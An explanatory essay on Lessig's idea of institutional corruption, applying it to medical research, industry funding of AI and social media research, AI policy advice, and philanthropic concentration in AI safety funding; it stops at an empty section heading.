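# Lessig's institutional corruption and the funding of AI research and policy

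## What Lessig means by institutional corruption

Institutional corruption is a term in political ethics for legal, accepted influences, most often money, that turn an institution away from its purpose. Dennis Thompson, the founder of Harvard's ethics centre, introduced the idea in a 1995 book on the US Congress. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, took it up in 2009 and extended it to medicine, finance, journalism, the law and universities. An institution can be corrupt in this sense even if everyone in it is honest and hard-working. People now make the same charge about AI, where companies fund much of the academic research and a few philanthropists fund much of the safety work. Whether the charge is fair depends on exactly what the term means, which is less obvious than the word "corruption" suggests.

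### Congress and its funders

Lessig developed the idea by studying Congress. In *Republic, Lost*, Lessig (2011) argues that bribery has almost died out at the federal level, and that the worse problem is how members pay for their campaigns. The Federalist Papers, the essays that defended the US Constitution before its ratification, describe the House of Representatives as a body that should depend on the people alone, and the framers set frequent elections to keep it so. But candidates also need money, and according to figures Lessig cites, less than 0.5 percent of Americans give most of what campaigns collect from individuals. Members therefore depend on both voters and funders, who often want different things. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption", which occurs when an institution comes to depend on a source of support that conflicts with the dependence it ought to have.

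Lessig's *Institutional Corruptions* (2013) illustrates this structure with an imaginary country called Lesterland, which is just like the United States except that it holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05 percent of the population, vote in the first. Everybody votes in the second, but only candidates who did very well among the Lesters can stand in it. The citizens keep the final say, but every candidate they can choose from has good reason to please the Lesters and hardly any reason to propose abolishing the Lester vote. Lessig chose 0.05 percent because about that share of Americans gave the legal maximum to a congressional candidate in 2010, and he admits that the cut-off is arbitrary.

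Institutional corruption, as Lessig describes it, doesn't require anyone to take a bribe. He imagines a company, Bexxon, which makes it known that it will spend $1 million in any district to defeat a representative who favours climate legislation. A representative hears of this and quietly removes a pledge from her website. She made no agreement, received no payment, and gained only a better chance of keeping her seat. Bexxon changed her conduct before spending any of the money. In everyday lobbying, which is gentler, lobbyists raise funds for members and members help the lobbyists' clients, but neither side ever trades one favour directly for another. Lessig calls the whole network of money, access, careers and favours an economy of influence. People who work inside one learn what keeps the support coming, and most of them believe, with some reason, that they are just doing their jobs.

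The evidence that this changes how Congress votes is poor. *Lawrence Lessig explains how money corrupts Congress*, a 2012 profile in Harvard Magazine, reports that studies find no apparent link between lobbyists' money and a legislator's vote on a given issue. Lessig responds that money affects what goes into bills, and says it kept single-payer health insurance out of the debate over President Obama's reform. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because the debate over single-payer never happened. Lessig's book includes firmer evidence about lobbyists. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose 24 percent of their lobbying revenue when that senator retires. Clients evidently pay for the connection, but the finding doesn't show what they get for it.

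Lessig's argument shifted a little between 2011 and 2015. In 2011 he rejected the view that unequal political speech is corrupt in itself. In the second edition of *Republic, Lost* (2015), he presents the crisis as one of equality and calls it "Tweedism", after the New York political boss William Tweed, who did not care who did the electing as long as he did the nominating. The older version is more useful outside politics, because equality among citizens is a standard for a legislature and it is hard to see what it would mean for a laboratory.

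### The definition of 2013

Lessig settled on a general definition of institutional corruption in 2013. It appears in the Edmond J. Safra Research Lab's *Project on Institutional Corruption*, a report on the research group he ran at Harvard. Under this definition, institutional corruption exists where a "systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" undermines an institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve that purpose. Weakened trust also counts, to the extent that the purpose requires trust.

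"Systemic" means regular and predictable, so a single bad grant or a single bent committee is not enough.

"Strategic" means that others use the influence to bring about the deviation. Laziness also makes institutions ineffective, but Lessig leaves it out because nobody uses it for that purpose. The person under the influence doesn't need to have a plan. In one of Lessig's examples, a drug company pays a doctor at a medical school to give regular talks. She comes to rely on the income, perhaps buys a house on a lake, and knows that the company can see which drugs she recommends. The company has the strategy, and she may never notice that her judgement has changed. Lessig also gives the example of a judiciary corrupted by ideology rather than money, where it is much less clear who the strategist would be. A strict reading of the clause excludes money that distorts an institution without anyone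 intending it to.

The phrase "legal, or even currently ethical" distinguishes institutional corruption from ordinary crime. "Currently" allows that the rules may change once people recognise the problem.

Lessig's definition centers on how an influence affects the institution. He compares the effect to that of a magnet held near a compass, whose needle still points steadily but in a slightly wrong direction. The deviation is the gap between what the institution does under the influence and what its purpose requires. The influence need not change every decision. Judges with an ideological slant will decide most cases just as other judges would, because most cases raise no ideological question. But to count as corruption, the influence must change something, even if only people's trust in the institution.

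The definition includes trust because some institutions cannot work without it. A public health agency whose advice is correct still fails if people have good reason to doubt it. Lessig illustrates this with research on BPA, a chemical in soft plastics. None of 13 industry-funded studies of low doses found evidence of harm, while 152 of 163 other studies did. He uses these numbers to show that most people who see them become less sure whether BPA is safe, whatever they thought before, and not to settle the question itself. Lessig and colleagues at Harvard then tested this reaction by giving participants short stories about doctors, politicians and product researchers, varying only how far the person's financial interest depended on a particular outcome. Trust fell in all three settings, though participants were never told that money had affected anything. Including trust in the definition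 makes institutional corruption easier to allege, since a critic can point to lost trust without showing that any result was distorted.

Lessig limits the idea to institutions that have a purpose, so people who dispute an institution's purpose will also dispute whether it is corrupt, even when they agree on the facts. Credit-rating agencies, for example, took fees from the firms whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they rated many of those securities too highly. Law & Liberty's *Cleansing Our Institutions the Lessig Way*, a sceptical review of a later book by Lessig, recounts how he hesitated over the case. If the agencies existed to make money, they were serving their purpose, and the fault lay with the government for relying on them. Lessig eventually decides that a rating has a fixed meaning, so inflating it was corrupt.

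The label also leaves open whether the influence is bad overall. Lessig is willing to speak of the corruption of the Mafia, and says that The Washington Post "corrupted" the Nixon presidency and was right to. He sees little reason to act if the benefits of a corrupting influence outweigh the harm, or if reform would do more harm than good. A shorter definition at the front of his March 2013 paper still included the word "illegitimately", but the later one omits it. Calling something corrupt while leaving open whether it is bad is odd, and philosophers have objected to this and to other parts of the definition.

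Anyone who accuses an institution of this kind of corruption therefore has to show:

1. **A purpose.** The institution has one, and the critic can state it clearly enough to tell success from failure.
2. **A regular influence.** It operates predictably, beyond a few episodes.
3. **Someone who uses it.** A person or body employs the influence to move the institution.
4. **A deviation.** The institution acts differently from how its purpose requires, finds the purpose harder to achieve, or loses trust that it needs.
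5. **A causal link.** The influence produces the deviation, and the two do not merely occur together.

Anyone who charges an institution with dependence corruption must also explain what it ought to depend on and why the new dependence conflicts with that. Even then, they have not shown that anyone should stop the funding.

Institutional corruption is related to three more familiar ideas, which are bribery, conflict of interest and regulatory capture. Bribery requires an exchange, which a prosecutor has to prove. Randy Cunningham, a California congressman, went to prison over more than $2.4 million that, according to the government, he took in return for defence contracts. A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's other interests could bias a professional judgement, but many conflicts never lead to any deviation. An American judge who owns one share in Exxon is barred from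 hearing a case against Exxon, though hardly anyone believes that one share would sway the ruling. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, will usually be a case of institutional corruption, but Lessig's term also covers bodies that regulate nobody, such as medical schools and newspapers.

### What Lessig took from Thompson

Thompson's book *Ethics in Congress* distinguished two kinds of corruption. In individual corruption, an official gains something personal, such as cash or a job for a relative, in exchange for promoting a private interest. In institutional corruption, the gain is political, such as a campaign contribution or an endorsement, and the official receives it under conditions that tend to promote private interests. Proving individual corruption requires showing that the official knew, or should have known, of the exchange. Proving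 institutional corruption requires showing only the tendency, not a guilty mind, and Lessig kept this standard.

But politicians are supposed to seek political gain, and a democracy relies on their wanting to win. For Thompson, then, the tendency counts as corruption only if it also damages the democratic process. He judges this by whether legislators decide on the merits, follow the rules and sustain public confidence.

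Lessig thinks Thompson's test fails in some important cases. Suppose one politician votes to keep a 90 percent rating from a large union, which turns out its members on election day. Another votes to keep a 90 percent rating from a business association, which directs campaign money to politicians it favors. Neither seems to be deciding on the merits, so on Thompson's test they look equally guilty or equally innocent. Lessig wants to say that only the business association corrupts, because every citizen has a vote but most could never afford to become funders. He gets this answer by asking whom the institution depends on rather than whether each politician decides on the merits.

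Thompson objected that institutional corruption and dependence are not the same thing. A politician can depend on a special mortgage deal, which looks like ordinary individual corruption, and lobbyists can gain improper access by travelling with a politician who does not depend on them. Lessig granted both points and replied that he had meant dependence corruption as only one variety of institutional corruption. Their main disagreement is over how to tell whether a dependence is improper. Thompson holds that one must first work out what the institution is for and what procedures it needs. Lessig answers that, in the case of Congress, one can simply see that the dependence is improper.

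It may be possible to assess corruption in Congress without Thompson's slower work of identifying an institution's purposes, because a founding text says that Congress should depend on the people. Universities and think tanks have no such text, and somebody always has to pay for them, so Thompson's approach seems unavoidable outside legislatures.

### From Congress to the university

Lessig also took the idea beyond legislatures. After a series of public lectures that began in 2009, he set up the Edmond J. Safra Research Lab at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics. The lab studied institutional corruption from 2010 to 2015 and counted 179 fellows and 588 publications, 182 of them blog posts. Much of the work concerned drug companies. Lisa Cosgrove studied commercial interests behind the American Psychiatric Association's treatment guidelines, Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied conflicts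 of interest at the US Food and Drug Administration, and Kirsten Austad studied the industry's dealings with medical students. Other fellows studied think tanks. Marie Gryphon Newhouse examined their ethical practices, and the journalist Brooke Williams pursued a project titled "Idea Laundering" on corporate-backed think tanks. Much of the lab's work itself depended on a gift from one donor, Lily Safra.

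Lessig drew the lab's results together in five lectures at the University of Chicago in 2014, which became the book *America, Compromised* (2018). Its abstract lists "the corporate capture of the academy" among the country's ills. According to *Under the influence* in University of Chicago Magazine, Lessig told the audience that the findings of supposedly unbiased researchers shift in their funders' favour. He said that even scholars who know the evidence believe themselves immune, like teenagers who are certain that three beers do not affect their driving.

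In a later podcast with Harvard Magazine, Lessig was more cautious. He was confident that money affects which problems academics work on and how other people receive their conclusions, but he saw no good way to measure whether it reverses those conclusions. The clearest example in the interview comes from Luigi Zingales, a professor at Chicago's business school. Business scholars need data from companies, and a scholar who uses it to report that chief executives earn far too much will soon lose access. Studying other questions is therefore safer for a scholar's career, even if no one falsifies anything or receives a payment.

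Lessig worries most about fields like law and economics, where scholars have room to shade their judgements. He includes technology policy debates, in which companies pay many of the academics. Engineers have less room, since a steel structure either bears the load or does not. It also matters whether scholars know who funds them. When Lessig taught at Chicago's law school, the dean waited until the end of the summer to tell professors which donors to thank for their research support, so they could not write to please those donors. Harvard Law School's *A Precarious State* describes one of Lessig's remedies, a pooled fund that would make this practice general by keeping researchers from knowing who pays for their work. Another remedy would have scholars certify that they take no money to testify for those who fund their research, which Law & Liberty's reviewer finds sensible but hard to police.

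### What medicine has measured

Researchers have measured the effect of company money best in medicine. The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in pooling medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, found in searches that ran to 2015, that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

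| Sponsored studies against others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

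A risk ratio of 1.27 means favourable results were 27 percent more common among sponsored studies. If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for this figure and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

The last row is surprising because the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how trials assigned patients to treatments and whether they followed those patients to the end. The usual kinds of sloppy work therefore don't explain the tilt in the results.

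Sismondo attributes this to companies' control over research. Between 70 and 75 percent of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for hire, and companies usually control the design, analysis and writing. They can choose a weak comparison drug, a convenient dose or a short trial, any of which can pass a quality check, and they can leave disappointing trials unpublished. Sismondo therefore argues that conflicts of interest among academics explain only part of the bias, and that much of it comes from research that companies produce themselves and place in the medical literature under academics' names. If so, medicine also has the strategic actor that Lessig's definition requires.

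The causal link is less certain than Cochrane's reviewers imply when they write that sponsorship "leads to" better results. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, and a company may fund drugs that it has good reason to think will work. That could explain part of the 27 percent. The gap has not obviously closed since then. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

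In a study that the Safra Center helped to fund and that Lessig described to Harvard Magazine, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of drug research that varied in both the quality of the method and the source of the money. Company funding lowered the doctors' confidence even when the method was excellent. Researchers in medicine have thus measured both the tilt in results and the loss of trust. Such measurement is unusually easy in medicine because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs address nearly the same question in nearly the same way, so researchers can sort the trials by funder and count the results.

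## The case that company money corrupts AI research and policy advice

Nobody has yet been able to compare the results of company-funded and other AI research the way Cochrane's reviewers did for medicine. AI papers are harder to compare, and the main conferences on language processing do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Critics of company funding have instead counted the ties between researchers and companies and pointed to the effects of similar ties in other industries.

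### What universities need from companies

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) put the critics' position most fully in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They want research on social media, search engines and AI to give governments an impartial account of how these products affect people, so that regulation can rest on evidence. But the companies that might be regulated hold most of the data and fund much of the research. The paper compares this to a world in which only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep quiet. It identifies both the purpose that a charge of institutional corruption needs and a dependence that conflicts with that purpose.

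Universities depend on companies partly for gifts and grants. Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have given universities hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Tech Transparency Project database described in Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024). Data and computing power matter at least as much. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, point out that recent advances in language processing needed more of both than most university laboratories can afford. Companies also hire academic researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry.

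Researchers who keep their distance from AI companies get less access. In the survey behind the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72 percent of AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. The respondents all belong to the coalition, whose members refuse Big Tech money, so they are the most likely to complain, but they also know best what researchers give up to stay independent. Lessig told Harvard Magazine that a school in need of research money has few places to go, especially if it is not Harvard, Yale or Stanford.

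Company money can bias a field without fraud. Suppose a field has many honest scientists, and some of them use methods that find harm less often than others do. A company can fund only the scientists whose methods suit it and then leave them alone. The grants help those scientists publish and get promoted, and after some years the field's findings favour the company although nobody has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. Companies can also pay for sound research that draws attention elsewhere, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies usually use such research to shift attention from the product to its users. Facebook produced a study that held users more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on labels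 and nudges that discourage people from sharing falsehoods.

Their most concrete example concerns statistics. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than 10 percent of the time. Studies of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and the equivalent figure was 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the drop as not significant. It would have passed under the standard used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, and the complaint is that Meta's researchers used a laxer standard when looking for good news. A handful of studies cannot establish a policy, but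 they suggest that companies have the means as well as the motive to steer research, which bears on whether anyone uses that influence. However, many of the examples involve companies' own staff rather than the universities the companies fund.

### Counting the ties in AI research

The best-known count of these ties grew out of a comparison with the tobacco industry. In 1954 cigarette companies, facing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to cooperate with public health experts and set up a committee to fund independent research. By 1986 its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, could claim more than $130 million in funding and nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused proposals that accepted that nicotine is addictive and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The motive became public only in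 1998, through litigation.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) argue that technology companies' money can serve the same ends as the tobacco industry's. It can buy good publicity, influence universities, shape what individual scientists study, and help companies find sympathetic academics to speak for them. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files, and that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes. That second admission is a good reason to consider their numbers separately from the comparison.

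"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 companies. It could determine whether 149 of them had received such funding, and 77 of those, or 52 percent, had received a grant or award at some point. Including past jobs and support during graduate study raised the share to 84 percent. Among professors with at least one recent paper on AI ethics, 58 percent had received research funding and 97 percent had some financial tie to the companies.

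These percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unclear. Of all the ethics authors, 39 percent had research funding and 65 percent had some tie, which could be as little as one internship as a student. Among professors who work on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had company grants, which is also 58 percent. Companies were evidently paying many AI researchers, but the figures don't suggest that they singled out the ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla's findings support the claim of a regular influence at four rich universities, though they leave open whether it changed anyone's work.

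Conference sponsorship is a weaker case. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, covers the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the ten that supported the most conferences. The post also gives 84 percent as the share of computer science professors with industry funding, which overstates what Abdalla and Abdalla found. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected in the comments that registration fees covered the core costs of every conference he had been involved with, while sponsors paid for extras such as student travel. If that is typical, the conferences could survive without the companies' money and do not depend on it in Lessig's sense.

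Two newer studies count papers instead of people. Bosten and Kleinberg took 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 and recorded where the authors worked. They found that 27.65 percent had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg call every such paper a conflict of interest, because under their definition any academic with a company affiliation has one. They did not examine whether these papers reach different conclusions from the rest, and the affiliations they counted are openly disclosed on the papers.

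Gnewuch and Ruas count only the funding that authors acknowledge. Their data cover about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences from 1998 to 2022, but not NeurIPS, a top machine learning conference that their database lacked. Companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures suggest that AI researchers do not depend mainly on companies for grants. But authors often don't acknowledge free computing time and access to data, for which they probably depend more on companies.

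The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Some of the difference may come from widely used tools such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library created by Meta, whose users cite the paper that introduced it. Company-funded papers also cite one another somewhat more than average, which Gnewuch and Ruas describe as insular, but in their results the same tendency is stronger among papers with other funding and among unfunded papers. The "recency bias" in their title is also slight, since company-funded papers cite work that is on average about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cite. Both studies support the claim of a regular influence on AI research, but neither identifies a deviation.

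### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most careful count so far covers a neighbouring field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or collaborated with those companies' staff. A paper has a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the period the journal requires authors to report, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

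| What the researchers counted | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% (5 to 12) |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% (10 to 17) |
| Papers that show a company tie anywhere in the text | 20% (15 to 25) |
| Papers with a disclosable tie, on checking | 49% (43 to 55) |
| The same, among 227 papers declaring no competing interest | 42% (36 to 49) |
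| Papers whose academic editor had a disclosable tie | 35% (27 to 42) |
| Named reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% (20 to 40) |

More than half of the papers with a tie therefore gave readers no sign of it. "Tie" is used broadly here, since the most common kind was past collaboration, and a link to Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. Some authors may not have thought that a joint paper from four years ago needed declaring. But public records also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked those records against editors' CVs, the records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

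Only 21 percent of the authors had a company tie, but these tended to be the prominent ones. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and those with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. The researchers also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. About a third of these editors had ties, which none of the published papers mentioned. Journals expect editors to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper. Editors with company ties failed to do so for 11 percent of the papers they handled, or about six papers, while editors without ties never failed to. Six is a small number, but it may be a sign that some of these scientists evaluate each other's work.

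Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80 percent of the papers had a company tie somewhere among authors, editors and reviewers. The evidence for this figure is much weaker than for the 49 percent. They found author or editor ties for 194 of the 295 papers, or 66 percent. For the rest they had to extrapolate, because journals rarely name reviewers. They found 82 named reviewers, spread over 49 papers, and assumed that anonymous reviewers have ties at the same rate and that every paper had two reviewers. If three in ten reviewers have a tie, about half of all pairs will include at least one who does. But reviewers who let a journal print their names may differ from those who don't, and a reviewer's old grant is weak evidence that a company influenced somebody else's paper.

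These counts are stronger evidence of a regular influence than anything yet published on AI. They also matter for trust, because readers cannot allow for a tie they don't know about. However, nobody measured whether readers trusted the papers less. Failing to disclose a tie breaks the journals' rules, so it is a kind of deviation. But there is no sign that the companies caused it, and authors with long-standing ties were no less likely to declare them than authors with brief ones.

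The best evidence of a deviation in the research itself is the choice of topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cite in common. If company ties had nothing to do with topic, about half of the papers in each group should have one. The groups on mental health, social networks and political behaviour fit that expectation. Ties were more common in work on how people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines. They were scarce in work on platform dynamics, where harms from a platform's own design would be most likely to show up. The misinformation group has nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, though its papers get about half as many citations each.

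This is what one would expect if companies were diverting attention from their products to their users. The mental health papers fit the theory less well, because company ties were no less common in them than in other papers, even though few subjects threaten social media companies more.

The finding also shows an association, not a cause, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may have changed what scientists study, or they may have chosen scientists who already studied those topics. Fame may attract company money rather than result from it. The researchers compared broad topics, not conclusions, so nobody yet knows whether company-tied papers on misinformation are more favorable to the platforms than independent ones. Other researchers will also find the ties hard to recheck because the team has not released the data, which would identify individuals. Two of the four researchers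 report small company ties of their own, including accommodation at conferences that Google and Meta paid for.

The topic shift is evidence of a deviation in social media research. It makes a similar deviation in AI research plausible, because Google, Meta and Microsoft are important in both fields and control data in both, but nobody has yet run the same check on papers about the harms of AI.

### Advice to governments

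Lessig's own worry about technology money began with policy advice. He told Harvard Magazine that a senator emailed him just before he testified to a Senate committee on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and accused him of shilling for big internet companies. The accusation shocked Lessig until he realized that almost everybody else in the field was taking money to testify, so the senator did not trust what he had to say either.

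A similar dispute has arisen over AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai, which future regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but it did not name those authors or their companies.

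Casper and colleagues are right that a policymaker might read the article differently if it listed the affiliations. They also take a side in the debate, since they think that demands for more evidence have often served to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and climate change. Twelve other authors signed the article, and the five may well have believed all of it. The episode shows a conflict of interest and plausible harm to trust, but a single article cannot establish a regular influence, and nothing in this one indicates that money changed the advice.

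Companies also pay policy institutes directly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants for 14 projects, totalling $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, lists recipients from across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation. The American Enterprise Institute will use its grant to work with the more liberal Urban Institute on how AI affects American workers. More than 400 people and organisations had applied, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

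The grants are small, averaging about $71,000 in cash per project, and OpenAI made the sums public. OpenAI's role in setting the questions is more interesting. Its call for proposals, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), started from a policy paper that the company had published in April, and invited people to "build on, refine, challenge" its ideas. The winning projects deal with how AI can broaden economic opportunity and how societies can become resilient as its capabilities advance. These are good questions, but they more or less presuppose that advance, and an institute that wanted to study whether governments should slow it down would have had a harder time fitting the brief. The grants are an example of an identifiable body using money to direct attention, which the counts of academic ties could not provide. It is too soon after the awards to say whether the institutes will write anything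 they would not otherwise have written.

OpenAI was less open about its funding of a Californian child-safety coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a finding by the San Francisco Standard that people involved in the coalition did not know OpenAI was funding it. The coalition is an advocacy group, not a research body, but the case is still evidence that funders use the influence their money gives them, because a company that only wanted to support child safety would have had little reason not to tell the campaigners.

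Lessig's original case, the influence of campaign money on Congress, now includes money from the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants stricter campaign finance laws, reports over $180 million in donations by AI companies and their leaders ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, all of it to political groups that can spend without limit or without naming their donors. These donations are evidence both of a regular influence and of someone using it, though some of the donors back rival groups and want different things from Congress.

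## The case that philanthropy makes AI safety work dependent

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Those who refuse company money need other funding, and much of it comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Critics suspect that the field has replaced dependence on companies with dependence on these two donors.

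### From one foundation to a whole field

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple rely on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker they co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff find and investigate projects, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Coefficient is the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that directs donations and careers to where it estimates they do the most good.

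The grants reach nearly every kind of organisation in the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists technical laboratories such as Redwood Research, training programmes for new researchers, and policy institutes including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient also paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests that evaluators use to check new models for hacking ability and biological risks before release.

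Philanthropic commitments to AI safety have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, compares these sums with what other philanthropic funders give.

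| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56 percent in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, some grants appear twice, and two of the smaller funders have no estimate for 2026. The list also omits governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Coefficient's comparison with climate philanthropy suggests that its share was lower in 2024. It implies that philanthropists gave AI safety roughly $450 million to $750 million that year. Coefficient's $168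 million would be 22 to 37 percent of that total, though the $168 million may leave out its policy grants. "Over half" fairly describes Coefficient's current share, but nobody has a precise figure.

The concentration is clearer in single grants. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. Coefficient's staff also recommended over $70 million for Redwood across two years, so Redwood may receive about as much per year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

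*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The comparison fits farm animal welfare, where Coefficient is the main or only funder, better than it fits AI safety, where a rejected applicant can at least apply to Longview. The OpenAI Foundation is a new alternative, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its arrival makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and more dependent on the value of an AI company.

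### Funders with shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. As the company went public in November 2026, he said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

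A donor anxious to protect an investment would hardly say that. Giving up the personal gain also removes the simplest motive for going easy on Anthropic. It is unclear whether the shares will pay for AI safety work, and outsiders cannot check while the non-profit is unnamed. If the shares do pay for it, the field's budget will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Coefficient has said that much of the funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes the remark and takes it to mean AI wealth, which is a reasonable guess, but Coefficient's announcement did not specify the assets.

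Careers and marriages also connect the two sides. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now works at Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving has rules for such conflicts among its own staff. Grant investigators must update a list of their interests at least once a year, and the legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or take someone off a case. These rules could catch a grantmaker whose spouse works for an applicant, but they don't address the source of the money, which is the same for every grant.

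### What a halved grant would do

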